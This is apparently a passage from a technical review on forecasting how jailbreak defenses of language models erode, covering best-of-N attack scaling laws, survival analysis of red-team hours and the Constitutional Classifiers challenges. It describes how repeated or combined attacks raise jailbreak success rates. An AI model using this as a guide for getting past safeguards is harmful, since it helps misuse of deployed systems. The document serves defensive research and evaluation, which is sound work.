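The constants a and b differ from model to model, and a larger b means that extra tries help the attacker more.

Suppose an attack achieves 10 percent of its goals within 10 tries and 30 percent within 100. With natural logarithms, −log(ASR) falls from 2.30 to 1.20, so ten times as many tries multiplies −log(ASR) by 0.52. Another tenfold increase gives 1.20 × 0.52 = 0.63, and e^(−0.63) is 0.53, so the law predicts a success rate of about 53 percent at 1,000 tries. In this example b is 0.28, the same value implied by the two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

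Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to the first 1,000 tries and forecast the success rate after 10,000 tries for text, or 7,200 for images and audio. The forecasts were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. They were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates, so they made the weakest defenses look better than they were.

Errors by the automated judge distorted some of the curves. The attack stopped as soon as the judge reported a success. If a person later overruled the judge, the request counted as unbroken even though the search had ended early. This made the success rates for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 appear to level off.

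### Goals of unequal difficulty

If every goal were equally hard and the tries were independent, a success rate of 10 percent after 10 tries would imply 65 percent after 100, not 30. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attribute the slower rise to differences in difficulty between goals. The chance that any single goal stays unbroken falls exponentially with the number of tries, but some goals are far harder than others and keep the average success rate down.

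Suppose a third of the goals have a 10 percent chance of breaking on each try, another third have a 1 percent chance, and the last third have a 0.1 percent chance. The table shows the share of each group broken.

| Tries | 10% goals | 1% goals | 0.1% goals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law only if there are enough very hard goals. Specifically, if p is a goal's chance of breaking on one try, the density of goals near p = 0 must be proportional to p^(b − 1). This also explains an exception that Hughes and colleagues had noticed. The success rate on one Llama 3 model rose faster than any power law because the attack broke every request within its budget and there was no group of very hard ones.

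A forecaster therefore needs to know how many goals are very hard, but a short test can't measure this directly. A simple method applies the formula for independent tries to each goal's observed success rate. If all 100 tries at a goal fail, the method sets its success rate to zero and predicts that no number of further tries will succeed.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by fitting a smooth curve, called a beta distribution, to the chances of all the goals together. From n tries per goal, they forecast the result of a larger number N with

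1 − ASR(N) ≈ (1 − ASR(n)) · (n/N)^α

where α comes from the fitted curve. If half the goals are unbroken after 100 tries and α is 0.3, about 25 percent should still be unbroken after 1,000.

Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the forecasting method used 100 tries to predict the result of 1,000. Its average error was 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. It could also estimate how many tries an attack needs to reach a 95 percent success rate. In one case it forecast 466 tries and the true figure was 484, and in another it forecast 382 and the true figure was 320.

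The same study shows why a result from a single try is a poor guide. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack started behind another but overtook it within 15 tries.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticize the usual way of fitting the power law, which is to draw a straight line through the success rates on a logarithmic graph. This method treats the points as independent, but they all come from the same set of tries, so their errors are correlated. The law may also hold only for large N, in which case a line fitted to small N has the wrong slope. Kazdan and colleagues also fit a beta distribution, and they recommend using most of the tries on goals that haven't broken yet, because whether an easy goal breaks on 25 or 75 percent of tries makes almost no difference to a forecast for 1,000 tries.

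The choice of formula matters as soon as the forecast goes beyond the data. In the earlier example, with success rates of 10 and 30 percent, a power law for the share of goals still unbroken fits both measurements exactly, as the original formula does. But it predicts a success rate of 46 percent at 1,000 tries instead of 53, and 58 percent at 10,000 tries instead of 72.

### The dispute over large numbers of tries

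Two papers from 2026 disagree about what happens after many tries. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that a strong attack changes the form of the law. When they added text optimized to weaken a model's refusals, the share of unbroken goals followed

1 − ASR(N) ≈ C · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN)

The last factor appears when even the safest request has some minimum chance of breaking on each try. A short test could easily miss it, because if μ is 0.001, the factor is 0.90 after 100 tries, 0.37 after 1,000 and 0.00005 after 10,000. Halder and colleagues saw this faster decline on a small Llama model, while a stronger GPT model stayed close to a power law under attack.

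Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that there is no fixed power law. In tests of up to 10,000 tries per request on small open models, the exponent kept rising, from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 tries. In Biroli's data, the exponential decline appears only because the test has a limited number of requests. Once the hardest request is almost the only one left, the average follows that request's exponential decline. With more requests in the test, this would happen later.

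Biroli replaces the beta distribution with a model that has fewer extremely hard goals. This model predicted the share of unbroken goals after 10,000 tries to within a factor of about 1.2, using a fit to at most 100 tries. The method of Feng and colleagues was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9 on the two models tested. On one of those two, though, the methods differed only once fewer than one goal in 1,000 remained unbroken, long after the defense had failed.

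This evidence is also limited because most of the attacks added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which requires white-box access. The main judge was also unreliable. When people checked replies from one model, they found that only 14 percent of those the main judge flagged were harmful, compared with 79 percent of those a second judge flagged. Biroli's forecasts remained accurate with the second judge's labels, which makes the result more convincing.

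The dispute isn't settled, and both sides may be right about their own data, since Halder and colleagues used optimized attacks and Biroli used random ones. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran measure an attacker's effort in computing power and fit a different curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, possibly short of complete success, whereas a power law approaches 100 percent if the attacker keeps trying.

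Extrapolating tenfold has reasonable support, but the results of extrapolating a hundredfold or more depend heavily on the formula. If Biroli is right that the exponent rises, a power law with a fixed exponent will make defenses look more durable than they are. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts erred in the same direction for the weakest models.

A company with millions of users receives many different prompts and needs to know how dangerous the worst one will be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each test prompt's probability p of producing a harmful output and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They draw a straight line through the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true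 probability. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether a problem needs attention but too rough for setting a precise limit.

None of these methods models an adaptive attacker. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that use the results of earlier tries, and Jones and colleagues assume that future prompts will resemble the test prompts. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues described earlier, only the attacker that could see its earlier attempts won any contests, so a forecast based on the other attacker would have been useless.

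### More hours of testing

Human testers do learn, so it makes more sense to measure their effort in hours than in prompts. The hazard is the rate at which breaks occur in a defense that hasn't broken yet, here measured per tester-hour. If the hazard has a constant value λ, the chance that the defense survives t hours is

S(t) = e^(−λt)

Suppose testers spend 1,000 hours on a defense and find no break. As with FAR.AI's random combinations, the 95 percent upper bound is still above zero. Here it is about 3 breaks per 1,000 hours, because at that rate the chance of finding none would be e^(−3), or about 5 percent. After release, equally skilled attackers could find up to about 30 breaks on average in 10,000 hours. The true number could be far lower, but the test can't rule out 30. Lowering the bound to one break per 10,000 hours would take 30,000 hours of testing without a break.

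Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the private test of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* uses a survey to estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the test, with a 90 percent interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The upper bound on the hazard is then 0.64 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours, or 0.40 to 0.93 given the uncertainty about the hours. Participants in the later public challenge had spent about 3,700 hours when the first person passed every level. At the upper bound, that much effort would produce 2.4 universal jailbreaks on average. The private result was therefore consistent with a team finding one in the public challenge, even before allowing for the different questions and system version.

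The hazard also depends on what counts as a break. In the private test, a universal jailbreak had to get the model to answer all ten questions. For the successor system, *Constitutional Classifiers++* defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions, each at least half as well as a model without safeguards would. The second standard is easier to meet, so the same defense would show a higher hazard under it.

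### Defenses that haven't broken yet

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as a patient's death or a machine's failure. It can use cases in which the event hasn't happened by the end of the study, which statisticians call censored. A defense that no jailbreak has broken during testing is censored, because its time to break exceeds the time tested by an unknown amount.

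Suppose testers attack five defenses. Three break after 40, 90 and 200 hours, and two are still unbroken when testing stops at 300 hours. Averaging only the three breaks gives 110 hours, which is too pessimistic because it leaves out the two best defenses. With a constant hazard, the better estimate divides the breaks by all the hours:

3 / (40 + 90 + 200 + 300 + 300) = 3/930, or one break per 310 hours

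The hazard need not be constant. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, use a version for separate time steps:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(t))

Here h(u) is the chance that a defense fails at step u after surviving until then. In the example, one of five defenses breaks at 40 hours, one of the remaining four at 90 and one of the remaining three at 200. The estimated share surviving beyond 200 hours is 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3, or 40 percent.

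Li and colleagues applied survival analysis to conversations in which a user challenged a language model's correct answer up to eight times. The event they studied, across nine models, was the first wrong answer rather than a jailbreak. The study shows that the method works on conversations with language models, but its results can't be used to estimate the hazard for a jailbreak defense attacked over weeks.

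Long forecasts depend heavily on how the hazard changes over time. The hazard may fall as testers run out of easy weaknesses, or rise as they learn how the defense works. A common choice, the Weibull model, makes the expected number of breaks proportional to t^k, where k is 1 for a constant hazard. After 1,000 hours without a break, the upper bound on the expected number of breaks for 10,000 hours is 3 × 10^k, or about 9 if k is 0.5, 30 if k is 1 and 95 if k is 1.5. A test with no breaks contains no information about k, so the forecaster has to take it from similar defenses or guess.

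### Patches and time after release

A patch changes the defense, so hours spent testing the old version are weaker evidence about the new one. Suppose testers spend 250 hours on each of four successive versions without finding a break. Pooling the hours gives an upper bound of 3 breaks per 1,000 hours, but this assumes that the versions are equally strong. Using only the 250 hours on the latest version gives an upper bound of 12 per 1,000.

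A careful analyst would start a new observation with every patch and, if the old version was still unbroken, treat it as censored on that date. Old data can still help if the analyst states how much the new version resembles the old one. The hazard should usually fall when a developer closes a known weakness, but it can also rise, as it may have when Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards.

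To convert attack hours into calendar time, a forecaster also needs to know how many hours attackers work each week. If the hazard is 0.1 breaks per 1,000 hours and attackers work 2,000 hours a week, a break should occur about once every five weeks. If publicity triples their effort, the average wait falls to less than two weeks, although the defense is no weaker.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a way to forecast harm instead of breaks. Each tester produces a curve that relates hours spent evading the safeguards to the number of harmful requests fulfilled. The developer adds time for obstacles tested separately, such as account bans, and extends the curves. It then estimates how the extra effort affects someone who wants to cause harm:

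p_after(r/Q + E(r)) = p_before(r/Q)

In this equation, r is the number of requests the person needs answered, Q is how many they would make per day without safeguards, E(r) is the time needed to evade the safeguards, and p is the chance of causing the harm after a given time. Someone who needs 60 answers at two a day would take 30 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds 20 days, that person needs 50 days to reach the same chance of success, and many people would give up before then.

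Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable limit, because a novice would need a long time to use the model's help. A developer that can fix the problem or restrict access within one month would be in time. The example, which they call a toy model, uses a hypothetical company and made-up inputs. They say the approach doesn't suit harms that need only a few requests or happen quickly. Because extending the curves is so uncertain, they recommend testing continuously after release.

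### More capable attackers

The main evidence on attackers' capability comes from *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), which covers more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models. The attackers used jailbreak methods that imitate human testers. Their success depended on the capability gap between attacker and target, and fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. If this trend continues, attackers whose ability stays the same, such as human testers, will do worse against each new generation of models.

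A defense that nobody updates faces the opposite trend, because its attackers can switch to newer models. A simple curve shows how a forecast could work:

ASR = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here d is the attacker's capability minus the target's, on a suitable scale. Suppose d is −2 at release, which gives an attack success rate of 12 percent. If the best available attackers gain one unit a year, the rate rises to 27 percent after one year and 50 percent after two. These numbers are invented, and a real forecast would need a slope fitted to data and a prediction of how fast attackers improve.

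Two results described earlier suggest that capability leaves a lot unexplained. AISI found that target models' capability explained little of the variation in their robustness, and changing the model that writes AutoDojo's attacks made little difference against PIGuard. Neither result contradicts the 2025 trend, because the first compares targets without varying the attacker and the second covers injections against only one filter.

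A weaker attacker can also compensate with more attempts, which a forecast based on capability alone would miss. Jones and colleagues used their method to predict whether a cheaper or a more expensive model would find the more dangerous prompt for the same money. They were right in 63 percent of cases, a little better than the 54 percent they would have got by always giving the more common answer. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79 percent of the time.

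### What can make a forecast fail

A new technique can make data on the old ones irrelevant. When Hughes and colleagues combined their attack with another known method, the number of tries needed to jailbreak Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 74 percent of the requests fell from 6,000 to 274. A forecast based on the first attack alone would have overestimated the tries needed by a factor of more than 20, although the model hadn't changed. New techniques can also change the hazard suddenly, or let a weak attacker beat a much stronger target.

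Sharing jailbreaks causes the most trouble for forecasts based on hours of work. A constant-hazard model assumes that each hour of work has the same chance of finding a break, but once someone posts a universal jailbreak, others can copy it in minutes. Analysts should therefore forecast the time to the first discovery separately from the number of people who use the jailbreak. Sharing matters less for a forecast over attempts by one fixed program, as long as nobody gives the program the new method.

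Better AI attackers, such as AISI's automated technique, make each hour of testing more productive, so a hazard measured in 2025 can underestimate the hazard in 2026 even if the defense hasn't changed. Recording the computing power and models used would help, but there is no agreed way to convert them into human hours.

Testers may also differ from real attackers. Companies can hire testers who are more skilled than most attackers, which makes a forecast too pessimistic. But paid testers usually follow a brief, which can leave out narrow jailbreaks like the one Amazon reported. They also have to obey the law, so Clymer and colleagues suggest asking experts to adjust for illegal methods, such as ways of getting new accounts after a ban. These adjustments rely on the experts' judgment because the data is missing.

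### Checking forecasts against later data

A forecast of erosion deserves trust only if it correctly predicts events that happen after it is made. Most checks so far don't meet this standard. Hughes, Feng, Biroli and their colleagues forecast how the same attack would do with more tries on the same model. Li and colleagues tested on held-out conversations, but these came from the same nine models as the training data. Such checks show that the mathematics works under stable conditions, but they leave out the changes in attackers that erode a defense in use.

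A better check would borrow the time-ordered split from malware research. A forecaster would use data up to the end of March, publish the forecast with a date, and compare it with breaks found from April to June. Each forecast should name the defense version, the definition of a break, the expected number of tester-hours and a probability. The Brier score then measures the error:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

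The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a break and the outcome, which is 1 if the break happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of a 20 percent chance of a break scores 0.64 if the break happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. Always answering 50 percent gives 0.25, so any useful method should score below that.

Li and colleagues' best models had an average Brier score of about 0.18, while Cox models, another common type, scored 0.34, which is worse than always predicting 50 percent. Yet the two types were almost equally good at ranking which conversations would fail first. A method can therefore correctly identify the weaker of two defenses and still be badly wrong about when either will break.

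Forecasters should also compare their predictions with a simple baseline, such as the assumption that the next version will break at the same rate as the last. For a detector that declines gradually, they should predict the attack success rate or accuracy at each date. If they predict only an average over the whole period, such as the area under time (AUT) used for malware detectors, an early error can cancel a later one.

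Little of the data needed for such tests is public. Companies announce successful jailbreaks but seldom publish how many hours unsuccessful testers spent, and the hours they do publish are often self-reported. Outsiders don't know how hard real attackers try, when each patch took effect, or whether two reported breaks used the same method. A company could publish monthly tester-hours and confirmed breaks for each version and severity level without revealing any attack. Even a few years of these records would show whether a constant hazard is a reasonable assumption or most defenses fall soon after release.
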